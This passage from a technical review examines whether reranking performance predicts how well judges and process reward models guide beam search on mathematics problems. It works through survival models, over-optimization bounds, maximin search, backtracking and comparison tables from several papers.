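The judges that gained from lookahead were generally the better rerankers. Across the three mathematics datasets, lookahead hurt only the two Prometheus 2 models and Themis 8B, which have the three lowest reranking scores on the leaderboard. This makes sense because lookahead makes each round of beam search similar to a reranking task. A reranking test is therefore better evidence about beam search with lookahead than without it.

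The PRM also gained in mathematics, although it was trained to score steps, so not all the gains come from giving judges a familiar kind of text. Lookahead gives any evaluator more information, because a completion shows one place where the prefix can lead. In the list example, the completion might show the generator losing count and arriving at 259. SFR-Judge 70B's improvement therefore does not show that it judged prefixes poorly given the limited information they contain.

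Lookahead also gives the judge more finished responses to choose from. In JETTS, greedily extending a surviving prefix and then greedily completing it reproduces the finished response that the judge saw in the previous round. A correct response can therefore stay among the candidates as long as the judge ranks it in the top five. Each round adds up to five new completions, so a ten-step search can show the judge up to 55 different responses, compared with ten in reranking. This larger pool may partly explain why SFR-Judge 70B usually solved more mathematics problems in beam search with lookahead than in reranking.

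### Why completing a prefix does not always help

Zhou and colleagues suggest that short pieces of text are easier for weak judges to assess than full solutions, even though prefixes are unlike the judges' training data. A weak judge may be able to assess two lines of algebra correctly but not a twenty-line solution. Completing the prefix would then create more chances for the judge to miss a mistake or be influenced by style. This explanation fits the results for the Prometheus 2 models and Themis, but the experiments did not test it separately from other explanations.

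The same problem may affect code. When most judges reranked finished programs, their choices did worse than the greedy response, so finishing a partial program gave them something they were already bad at judging. The PRM specialises in mathematics and had no training that would help it check the rest of a program.

Lookahead is also a noisy measure of value, because JETTS completes each prefix only once. Suppose that the judge always recognises correct answers, and that each completion in the example is correct with probability equal to its prefix's value. The clumsy prefix then has a correct completion and the list an incorrect one in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. In the other 44%, the completions are both right or both wrong, so the judge has to guess. It therefore prefers the better prefix only 48% + 22% = 70% of the time, although that prefix is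 three times as likely to succeed.

More completions would reduce the noise. With 16 per prefix, the clumsy prefix would have more correct completions about 99% of the time. The generator would have to sample them, because greedy completion produces the same text every time. For ten prefixes, it would have to generate 160 completions per round instead of ten, and the judge would have to assess them all.

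## How selection errors build up over a beam search

A judge that ranks unfinished responses fairly well may still be bad at guiding a beam search, because it has to get the ranking right many times and the search cannot recover a discarded prefix. A small risk of a serious mistake in each round can add up to a large risk over the whole search.

Repeated selection could make an evaluator do worse in beam search than in reranking, or it could change which evaluator does best. Only the second undermines the use of reranking as a proxy for beam search. Much of the research on search guided by PRMs compares the two methods using a single PRM, so it provides evidence about how much performance drops but not about whether the best evaluator changes.

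### A simple model

Call a prefix viable if the generator has a realistic chance of reaching a correct answer from it. Suppose that at least one viable prefix survives each round of selection with probability q, as long as one survived the round before. Suppose also that if one survives every round, the judge's final choice is correct with probability s. After T rounds:

P(correct answer) = q^T × s

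A reranking test gives a rough estimate of s but no estimate of q. The table shows how often two judges with s = 0.8 would find the correct answer.

| Rounds before the final choice | Judge with q = 0.98 | Judge with q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reranking) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The two judges are equally good at reranking and differ by three percentage points in a single round, but after ten rounds they are 17 points apart. Better reranking could not close this gap. Even if the judge with q = 0.95 always made the right final choice, it would succeed only 60% of the time, because the search would have lost every viable prefix in the other 40% of cases.

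### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that good early selection improves the later candidates. Suppose a solution has two stages and the generator gets each one right 20% of the time. A single response is then correct 4% of the time, and ten independent responses include a correct one 34% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any reranker can reach by choosing among them.

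A (10,2)-search keeps five of ten first-stage candidates and samples two extensions of each. If the judge always preferred a correct first stage to an incorrect one, more of the second-stage attempts would start from promising prefixes, and the final ten candidates would include a correct response 53% of the time. If the judge chose the five survivors at random, this would happen 31% of the time, slightly less often than with independent responses. Beam search can therefore beat reranking by a wide margin with a good judge and lose to it with a bad one, so differences in judges' ability to assess prefixes matter even more than the survival model suggests.

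The model also uses the same q for every problem, which makes it too pessimistic, because a judge probably makes most of its mistakes on a minority of difficult problems. If q is 1 on half the problems and 0.9 on the other half, the average is still 0.95, but the success rate after ten rounds is 54% rather than 48%. Mistakes concentrated on a few problems lower the success rate less than the same number spread across many, because further mistakes don't matter once a search has failed.

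The model also treats viability as all or nothing. If a search drops a prefix with a 60% chance of success and keeps one with a 5% chance, the model still counts the round as a success because the remaining prefix is viable. Conversely, generators sometimes correct their own errors, so a prefix that contains a mistake can still lead to a correct answer.

### Why overrated prefixes win

An evaluator's score for a prefix reflects both the prefix's merit and some error, so picking the highest score favours overrated prefixes as well as good ones. Suppose each bad prefix has an independent 2% chance of being overrated enough to beat every good one. With nine bad prefixes among the candidates, the chance that at least one beats every good one is 1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 17%. With 63, it is about 72%. The evaluator is just as accurate in the larger pool but has more chances to make a rare mistake. This is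 how over-optimization happens, in which harder selection on an imperfect score raises the score while true quality stalls or falls.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this effect mathematically. They model a PRM's score as the prefix's true value plus a bounded bias and a random error that follows a normal distribution. For a search that keeps only the top-scoring prefix in each round, they prove that:

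P(top prefix is not viable) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^g × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^b]

Here g is the number of viable prefixes, b is the number of non-viable ones, σ is the standard deviation of the random error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Γ is the largest lead a viable prefix has over a non-viable one before the random error is added.

The proof sets a threshold λ above the highest score that a viable prefix would get without random error. Φ(λ/σ)^g is a lower bound on the chance that every viable prefix stays below the threshold. The part in square brackets is a lower bound on the chance that at least one non-viable prefix exceeds it. If both happen, a non-viable prefix scores highest. The result holds for every λ, so the most informative λ is the one that gives the highest bound.

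For example, suppose σ and Γ both equal 1. If two of ten prefixes are viable, the search picks a non-viable one at least 21% of the time. If only one is viable, the minimum rises to 39%. A weaker generator therefore makes the same evaluator more likely to fail, because it supplies fewer viable prefixes and more non-viable ones that could score well by chance. Sampling more candidates may also add viable prefixes, so it does not always increase the risk. Joo and Klabjan conclude that the net effect depends on whether the influence of viable or non-viable prefixes grows faster, and that a larger pool may not help if viable prefixes are rare.

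Keeping several prefixes provides a lot of protection. With w survivors, the search loses every viable prefix only if at least w non-viable prefixes outrank all the viable ones. In the example with two viable prefixes out of ten, keeping five instead of one lowers the minimum risk from 21% to about 1%. The true risk may be higher, especially if errors are not independent. Prefixes in a beam search often share most of their text, so an evaluator that overrates one is likely to overrate its siblings.

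The paper also extends the result to several steps, where the probability that the search still has a viable prefix at the end is at most the product of the survival probabilities at each step. This is the same as the survival model, but with a different q for each round. A search that kept one prefix and had a 21% risk of losing viability in each of ten rounds would still be viable at the end at most about 9% of the time.

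Joo and Klabjan's proof shows that the deeper a search goes, the more likely it is to have already made an irreversible mistake. They describe bad prefixes as increasingly likely to receive spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper, which doesn't quite match the proof. The proof assumes that the PRM's errors shrink or stay the same as a solution progresses, which is reasonable because later prefixes contain more evidence.

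### Selecting for variety

The remedy that Joo and Klabjan propose, maximin search, avoids filling the beam with similar prefixes. An ordinary beam search keeps the set of prefixes with the highest total score. Maximin search keeps the set that maximises:

total score − B × √(sum of similarities)

The sum covers every ordered pair of prefixes in the set, including each prefix paired with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from the PRM's internal representation of the text. B reflects how large the PRM's errors might be. If similar prefixes have similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain, so the method chooses the set with the best guaranteed score.

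Suppose a search keeps two prefixes and B is 0.1. Two nearly identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.89, and an unrelated one scores 0.85. The similar pair totals 1.79, and subtracting a penalty of 0.1 × √4 = 0.20 leaves 1.59. Pairing the 0.90 prefix with the unrelated one gives 1.75 − 0.1 × √2 = 1.61, so maximin search keeps that pair. If the PRM has overrated the approach in the 0.90 prefix, the search can still continue from the unrelated one.

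The researchers tested maximin search with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and two small generators. The same PRM also reranked finished responses and guided an ordinary beam search that kept a quarter of the candidates in each round. These are the accuracies on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Generator and number of candidates | Reranking | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
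| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search scored 0.6 to 4.4 points higher than ordinary beam search here, with almost no extra running time. The average relative gain in the paper's abstract is much larger, at 17–35%, because it gives heavy weight to two AIME competitions. Each has only 30 problems, and the generators solved very few of them.

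Ordinary beam search did worse than reranking in nine of the 16 combinations of generator, dataset and number of candidates, better in five and the same in two. With Phi-3.5-mini and 64 candidates, it beat reranking on all four datasets. Repeated selection therefore does harm, but the harm does not always outweigh the benefits of guiding generation.

In another experiment, Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. At a noise level of 1.0, accuracy fell by a relative 12.7% for ordinary beam search and 1.4% for maximin search. This supports their explanation of why variety helps. But they did not add noise to the reranking scores, so the experiment does not show that beam search is more sensitive to errors than reranking.

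### A broader comparison with reranking

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether tree search improves on reranking. The test covers 23 sets of mathematics problems and uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM from JETTS, as the evaluator.

Reranking eight responses by the PRM's score for the last step gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search, which sampled six extensions of each surviving prefix and kept the best four prefixes overall, reached 71.8% or 71.9%, depending on how it used the scores. Its accuracy was not statistically significantly different from reranking's, but it generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent responses was correct on 79.8% of problems, so both methods fell well short of what the generator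 could do.

Searches that kept only one prefix did significantly worse than reranking, reaching 71.6% when they chose from six extensions at each step and 71.2% when they chose from 20. A reliable evaluator would have benefited from the extra candidates. Cinquin and colleagues could not tell from this result alone whether the generator had failed to produce better steps or the PRM had failed to select them, but reranking had missed correct responses, which suggests that the PRM was at least partly responsible.

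They also measured how well the PRM's scores at different points in a solution predicted whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The early scores are the least reliable, which is a problem for beam search because its first cuts determine which approaches it can still pursue. The paper describes this pattern as reliability falling with reasoning depth, which could be misread as the scores getting worse as a search goes on.

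Some of that decline is inevitable, because the start of a solution seldom determines the answer. But the PRM's scores also tracked correctness less closely on the other datasets than on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training problems.

Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank of the tree-search methods in the study. It completes solutions from different prefixes and uses the PRM's scores for those solutions to select which prefixes to explore further. Like lookahead, it relies on the PRM's most trustworthy scores.

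Cinquin and colleagues tested only one PRM with one generator, so their study doesn't test whether reranking puts evaluators in the same order as beam search does. It also doesn't show how much beam search could help a weaker generator, such as Llama 8B, which gained a lot from the same PRM in JETTS.

### Search budget and problem difficulty

A larger budget can make the evaluator's mistakes more harmful. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates independent responses without guidance. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished response is correct. The evaluators were a PRM trained on step labels and an outcome value model, which estimates a prefix's value.

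The table gives the percentage-point difference in coverage between beam search and repeated sampling on MATH, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Evaluator and number of finished responses | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
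| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

When each method produced one response, beam search did better than repeated sampling at every level. This comparison favours beam search because it sampled eight candidates for each step, while repeated sampling wrote a single response. With 32 responses, beam search did worse at every level, although it still sampled eight times as many steps.

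The single-response gains were largest on problems of moderate difficulty. Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). This is probably because the generator often solves easy problems without help, and on the hardest problems it produces few viable prefixes for the evaluator to find.

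To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed every candidate prefix four times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a prefix as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In searches that used the value model to keep eight of 64 prefixes, they attributed 77% to 89% of failures to selection, meaning that valid prefixes were available at some step but the search kept none of them. They attributed the rest to the generator, which had produced no valid prefix at some step.

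This threshold is lenient. A prefix counts as valid if one of its 16 completions succeeds, but an evaluator could reasonably rank it below others that look more promising. Some completions may also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the finding that discarding valid prefixes was a common cause of failure.

Larger pools did not solve the problem. Yu and colleagues varied the number of first-round candidates up to 256. As the pool grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but how often the evaluators kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The analysis of lucky errors predicts this when bad candidates are numerous and the evaluator is not accurate enough to separate them from the good ones.

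Both models' deficits grew on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers trained the models without Level 5 problems and then tested them on that level, the value model's deficit at 32 responses increased from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The PRM's deficit, already large, grew only from 37.8 to 39.1 points.

These results do not show that reranking beats beam search at large budgets. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any response is correct, but a user who receives one response still needs an evaluator to pick a correct one. The independent samples might contain more correct responses and be harder to choose from. The study provides strong evidence that selection errors can cancel the benefits of search, but no evidence about how evaluators rank by reranking performance.

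### Backtracking

Ordinary beam search makes selection errors permanent, but other algorithms can return to an earlier point in the response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of backtracking in methods that sample a response one step at a time, with an evaluator adjusting the probability of each possible next step.

One of their examples shows how an evaluator can become useless when its judgement lags by one step. A generator writes a string of zeros and ones, choosing each with equal probability, and the reward increases with the number of ones. With accurate guidance, it would write a one about 73% of the time. Suppose the evaluator scores each prefix correctly, except that it ignores the latest digit. The score then shows whether the previous digit was a good choice but doesn't help in choosing the current one, so guided sampling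 still writes a one only half the time, as it would without an evaluator.

A judge of mathematical solutions might have a similar weakness if it recognised a bad approach only after seeing where it led. Beam search offers some protection because it can keep both approaches for a round and discard the worse one later, but this doesn't help if it drops the better one before the difference becomes clear.

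Small errors also accumulate in an example where each response is a string of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is correct. The evaluator is accurate except that it overrates prefixes ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, guided sampling writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In 1,000 letters this produces about 24 extra a's, one and a half times the typical random variation. All the strings are still correct, so the error affects which correct answers the method produces, not how many. The example is more relevant to tasks that need varied or representative responses than to picking one right answer.

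To limit such errors, Rohatgi and colleagues developed VGB, a method that repeatedly either adds a step to the current prefix or removes the latest one. It is more likely to add a step if the generator gives it a high probability and the evaluator scores it highly. They prove that VGB can get as close as desired to the target distribution of responses if the evaluator's errors on prefixes stay within a fixed factor and the method has an exact score for finished responses. In the second example, the bias towards a would disappear.

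To achieve this guarantee, the basic version of VGB needs a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the response length, although a modification can reduce this to the square. The guarantee also requires an exact score for finished responses, which most judges can't provide. In experiments, VGB did better than simpler methods on several measures, but the tasks were small, such as completing sequences of brackets and writing test cases for a Python function.

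Rohatgi and colleagues show that the damage from a given error depends on the search algorithm, though they do not compare evaluators or test JETTS-style beam search. A judge that recognises mistakes one step late could be nearly useless in a search that only moves forwards but valuable in one that backtracks, and no reranking score could distinguish between these cases.

### Whether the order of evaluators changes

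Repeated selection can change the ranking of evaluators if some of them make more mistakes than others on a particular generator's prefixes. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses one possible reason. A PRM learns from examples written by certain models, so its scores may be unreliable for text that looks very different from those examples.

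They model the resulting loss as follows:

expected accuracy ≤ starting accuracy − T × ε × ρ × Δ

At each of T steps, the candidates include an unfamiliar prefix with probability ε. When they do, the PRM selects wrongly with probability at least ρ, and each wrong selection reduces the chance of success by at least Δ. If ε is 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, ten steps reduce the chance of success by at least ten percentage points.

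Unlike in the survival model, a search in this model can make a mistake without failing completely. The model assumes that the PRM never errs on familiar prefixes, which is too optimistic, and that every error lowers the chance of success by at least a fixed amount, which cannot hold once that chance is close to zero. But it offers a plausible explanation for differences between evaluators. PRMs trained on different data could have different values of ε for the same generator, and a longer search would magnify the effect of that difference.

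Their method rechecks doubtful scores. It runs the PRM several times on the same prefix while randomly switching off parts of its network, and treats large variation between the scores as a sign of uncertainty. In one case, the PRM scored an incorrect step 0.85 and a correct one 0.76, but the incorrect step's score varied much more (variance 0.032 vs. 0.001). The search runs extra evaluations on prefixes that are both uncertain and promising. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and Math-Shepherd as the PRM, removing the uncertainty estimates reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 57.7%.

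Repeated scoring cannot correct every error. The proof that repeated scoring slows the growth of losses assumes that the PRM's scores are right on average. If a PRM consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake, every run may give that mistake a high score.

Song and colleagues used three PRMs for both reranking and beam search with the same five generators, though they do not discuss whether reranking predicts the order of evaluators in beam search. In their results, the order of the PRMs differed between the two tasks for two generators on MATH-500 and for four on AIME 2024, which has so few problems that the order is likely to change by chance.

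The clearest case on MATH-500 involves Qwen2.5 3B, with accuracies averaged over budgets from 4 to 256 candidates. Math-Shepherd and a Skywork PRM were almost equal in reranking, at 77.1% and 76.8%. In beam search, Math-Shepherd fell to 69.9% while Skywork rose to 78.7%. Similarly, the two judges in the survival model had equal reranking scores but differed greatly in beam search.

For the other generator whose order changed on MATH-500, the two PRMs that swapped places were also within half a point of each other in reranking. So on the larger dataset, no PRM with a clear lead in reranking lost it in beam search, but two PRMs that nearly tie in reranking can differ by almost nine points in beam search. All of these evaluators are PRMs, whereas the JETTS advice concerns judges, which usually aren't trained to score steps.

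## Process reward models tested in both reranking and beam search

JETTS has no reranking score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that beat every judge when Zhou and colleagues used it for beam search on mathematics problems, but other tests show that it is also a strong reranker. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the PRM chose among eight responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem, its choices were correct 67.6% of the time on average across seven datasets, compared with 66.2% for the most common answer. The paper also tested two general-purpose language models as pairwise judges in a knockout tournament. QwQ-32B-Preview matched the PRM at 67.6%, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached 66.6%. These are not the judges in JETTS, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the PRM's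 success in beam search is consistent with its reranking performance.

Two other papers provide more direct evidence by testing several PRMs in both reranking and beam search. Like JETTS, neither uses an ORM to guide a search.

### Ten PRMs in reranking and guided greedy search

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared its own model with nine other PRMs. All ten have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so differences in size can't explain any agreement between the two tasks, whereas in JETTS they could explain part of it. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In reranking, each PRM chose among eight finished responses. In guided greedy search, the generator wrote eight candidates for each step, and the search kept the one with the highest score until the solution was complete. This search keeps only one prefix, so it can't recover from a bad choice as easily as the search in JETTS, which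 keeps five.

The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics datasets.

| PRM | Reranking | Guided greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| R-PRM | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| Math-PSA | 47.2% | 44.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 47.0% | 43.8% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | 44.3% | 43.0% |
| Llemma-PRM800K | 43.9% | 43.2% |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | 43.4% | 42.9% |
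| ReasonEval | 43.1% | 40.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 42.3% | 42.8% |

(The paper prints a reranking average of 47.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, but its six scores average 47.0%.)

The two orders are almost the same. Their rank correlation is 0.96, or 0.93 with the printed average, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones. The same PRM is best for reranking and beam search, and 42 of the 45 possible pairs of PRMs are in the same order in both tasks.

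The three pairs that change places are Math-PSA and Skywork, RLHFlow-DeepSeek and Llemma, and ReasonEval and Math-Shepherd. The PRMs in each pair are less than a point apart in reranking, which is well within the noise, since each average has a standard error of about 2 points if the problems are a random sample. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 only 40, but each counts as much towards the average as MATH-500, which has 500. One more correct answer on AIME raises a PRM's average by 0.56 points. Noise also affects the agreement at the top, because four AMC problems account for 1.7 of the 2.6 points by which R-PRM leads in beam search.

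On MATH-500 alone, the five PRMs with the highest averages score between 80.0% and 82.2% in reranking, and the other five score between 75.2% and 76.8%. In beam search, the first group scores between 77.8% and 81.0%, and the second between 73.0% and 74.8%. Within the groups, however, 8 of the 20 pairs change order between reranking and beam search. Reranking therefore identified the better half of the PRMs but was little help in ordering them within each half.

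Zhang and colleagues ran a similar greedy search with three PRMs, and the averages followed the order of their reranking results:

| PRM | Reranking | Guided greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 62.2% |

The three PRMs ranked in the same order in both columns, even though reranking used a mathematical Qwen model as the generator and search used a general one. But the best PRM is also about ten times the size of the other two.

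### Seven PRMs in reranking and beam search

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. Its beam search used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, kept four prefixes and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways. Qwen3-1.7B also wrote the responses for one of the paper's reranking tests, in which each PRM chose among 8 to 128 responses.

All the PRMs below except Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B started from Qwen3-4B and differ mainly in what they were trained on. Outcome labels are much cheaper to collect than human step labels because they show only whether the whole response is correct, not whether each step is valid.

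| PRM | Training signal | Reranking, MATH-500 | Beam search, MATH-500 | Beam search, Gaokao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Filtered automatic step labels, on a large scale | 79.9% | 74.9% | 57.8% |
| Joint-Supervised PRM | Human step labels, plus outcome labels for the last step | 78.8% | 75.5% | 62.4% |
| CRM with outcomes | Position of the first error, plus outcome labels | 78.6% | 68.9% | 55.8% |
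| RSP | Human step labels and outcome labels, linked across steps | 78.3% | 78.1% | 65.7% |
| OVM | Outcome labels, applied to every step | 77.9% | 74.4% | 63.2% |
| Supervised PRM | Human step labels | 76.0% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Pseudo-Label PRM | Human step labels, plus the model's own confident predictions | 65.8% | 66.1% | 53.2% |

The reranking figures are averages across the different numbers of responses, and the beam-search figures are averages across the three ways of extending prefixes. Gaokao is a set of problems from China's university entrance exam.

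RSP (reasoning state propagation) is the researchers' own method. It estimates the probability p that a solution is free of unresolved errors, and updates it after each step:

p(new) = p(old) × (1 − break) + (1 − p(old)) × repair

"Break" is the probability that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and "repair" is the probability that it fixes an earlier error. If p is 0.90, break is 0.10 and repair is 0.30, the new value is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.84. Because each value depends on those before it, an outcome label on the finished response can also train the scores of earlier steps.

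On MATH-500, the rank correlation between reranking and beam search performance is 0.64, and 15 of the 21 pairs of evaluators keep their order. With only seven evaluators, about 7% of random orders would agree at least this well. The other six pairs switch order. RSP ranks below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Joint-Supervised PRM and CRM in reranking but above all three in beam search. OVM also moves above CRM, the Joint-Supervised PRM above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the Pseudo-Label PRM above the Supervised PRM.

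Some of these reversals are too large to be noise. If exactly one of two PRMs succeeds on 10% of the 500 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points; at 20%, it is 2 points. The top five PRMs in reranking are within 2 points of each other, so they are effectively tied, but in beam search they are spread over more than 9 points. CRM is 0.3 points ahead of RSP in reranking but 9.3 points behind it in beam search on MATH-500 and 9.9 behind on Gaokao. The lead OVM gains over CRM in beam search, 5.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.4 on Gaokao, is also probably real. The Joint-Supervised PRM's 0.6-point lead over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH-500 could easily be chance.

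A team relying on reranking results would have chosen Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B over RSP, but in beam search its accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower than RSP's on MATH-500 and 7.9 points lower on Gaokao.

A large lead in reranking can disappear in beam search. The Supervised PRM is 10.2 points ahead of the Pseudo-Label PRM in reranking but 4.9 points behind it in beam search on MATH-500. The two are about equal on Gaokao, so it isn't clear that the Pseudo-Label PRM is better at guiding a search.

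A single response from the generator is correct 65.8% of the time. The Pseudo-Label PRM barely improves on this in either task, so its reranking result would be enough to rule it out. The Supervised PRM raises accuracy by ten points in reranking but lowers it below the single-response baseline in beam search. Anyone who tested it only in reranking would have concluded that it was clearly better than using no evaluator.

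The training signals may explain this. The Supervised PRM was trained to judge whether the steps so far are valid, while OVM was trained to predict from each prefix whether the response would succeed, which is close to predicting the prefix's value. OVM is only 1.9 points better than the Supervised PRM at reranking but 13.2 points better in beam search. The Joint-Supervised PRM fits this explanation less well, because its outcome labels apply only to the last step of a response, yet it does 14.3 points better in beam search than the Supervised PRM. Training on the outcomes of finished responses can evidently improve a PRM's scores for prefixes. The Joint-Supervised PRM was also trained on three responses with outcome labels for every one with step labels, so the larger amount of training data may have helped too.

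Gan and colleagues also removed parts of RSP one at a time. When outcome labels could still train the final score but no longer affected earlier steps, reranking accuracy, averaged over six generators, fell by 0.5 points, while beam-search accuracy fell by 6.7. Increasing the share of outcome data in training raised beam-search accuracy from about 69% to over 72% but left reranking accuracy almost unchanged.

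The study is a limited test of the proxy because the researchers built most of the PRMs as baselines for their own method, using only a fifth of the available human step labels. Released models may not show such extreme differences.

### Differences between generators

The ranking of PRMs can also change when only the generator changes. Gan and colleagues' reranking results on MATH-500 include another PRM, the original version of CRM, which did not use outcome labels. The table compares five of their PRMs on outputs from three of their six generators.

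| PRM | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single response) | 69.0% | 65.8% | 51.6% |
| Original CRM | 77.8% | 79.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.1% | 79.9% | 61.0% |
| RSP | 76.1% | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| OVM | 75.5% | 77.9% | 62.4% |
| Supervised PRM | 74.6% | 76.0% | 46.0% |

The original CRM is the best of the PRMs for Llama, but it is barely better than a single response for the DeepSeek model. OVM scores 2.3 points lower than the original CRM with Llama and 10.3 points higher with DeepSeek. The Supervised PRM improves results for the first two generators but worsens them for the third.

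CRM scores a response by the probability that no error has occurred so far, so its score can't recover after a mistake. The DeepSeek model learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, and such models often notice and correct their own mistakes. This might explain part of CRM's poor result, but it can't explain all of it, because the version of CRM with outcome labels has the same limitation and reaches 60.0%.

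For the seven PRMs tested in beam search, reranking results with Qwen3-1.7B predicted beam-search results with the same model better than they predicted reranking results with the DeepSeek model. The rank correlations were 0.64 and 0.31, respectively.

PRM rankings are more consistent across closely related generators. Zhang and colleagues used 11 PRMs to rerank responses from the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, and the PRMs' average scores with the two generators had a rank correlation of 0.84. The two best PRMs were the same for both generators, as were the two worst. The other seven were within 0.7 points of each other with the 7B generator, and their order changed with the 72B one. Whether a PRM beat majority voting also depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did so with the 7B generator but fell slightly short with the 72B one, at 69.9% against 70.2%.

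Whether search beats reranking also depends on the generator and PRM. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of PRMs, generators and search methods on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Reranking usually beat search with Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow PRMs, while search usually did better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. The 7B Skywork and Qwen PRMs were also the better rerankers in She and colleagues' results. If strong rerankers gain from search and weak ones lose, search widens the differences between PRMs without changing their order, so reranking performance predicts which PRMs do best in search.

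Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data, which harms search more than reranking. They also found that search worked better than reranking for small generators but worse for large ones. With 72B generators, reranking was the best method at every level of difficulty, so a team using a generator of that size may have little reason to choose an evaluator for beam search.

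A PRM's training data can also affect the length of the solutions a search produces. Both RLHFlow PRMs started from Llama 3.1 8B, but one was trained on Mistral responses averaging 237 tokens and the other on DeepSeek responses averaging 333. At the same search budget, the DeepSeek version led the generator to write nearly twice as many tokens.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The search with the Mistral version of the PRM took 890 tokens to reach 660, which contains a forbidden digit, yet the PRM gave the step that proposed this answer a score of 0.87. The search with the DeepSeek version tried one number after another and reached the correct answer, 2220, in 2,419 tokens. A preference for short steps can only affect the choice among existing responses in reranking, but in a search it can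 stop the generator from writing the longer solution.

### Turning step scores into one reranking score

A PRM gives each step a score, but reranking needs one score for the whole response. Common rules are to take the lowest step score, multiply the step scores, or use only the last step's score. The best rule depends on what the scores mean.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the product estimates the probability that the whole solution is free of errors, and the minimum is the score of the step most likely to be wrong. If each score instead estimates the value of the prefix, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty several times.

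Suppose a PRM estimates value and scores the three steps of a correct solution 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, because the approach looked unpromising at first. It scores the steps of a wrong solution 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Rule | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.10 | Correct |
| Last step | 1.00 | 0.40 | Correct |

The product also has a weakness, since it penalises long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, while four steps scored 0.90 each have a product of 0.66. The shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps has a lower score.

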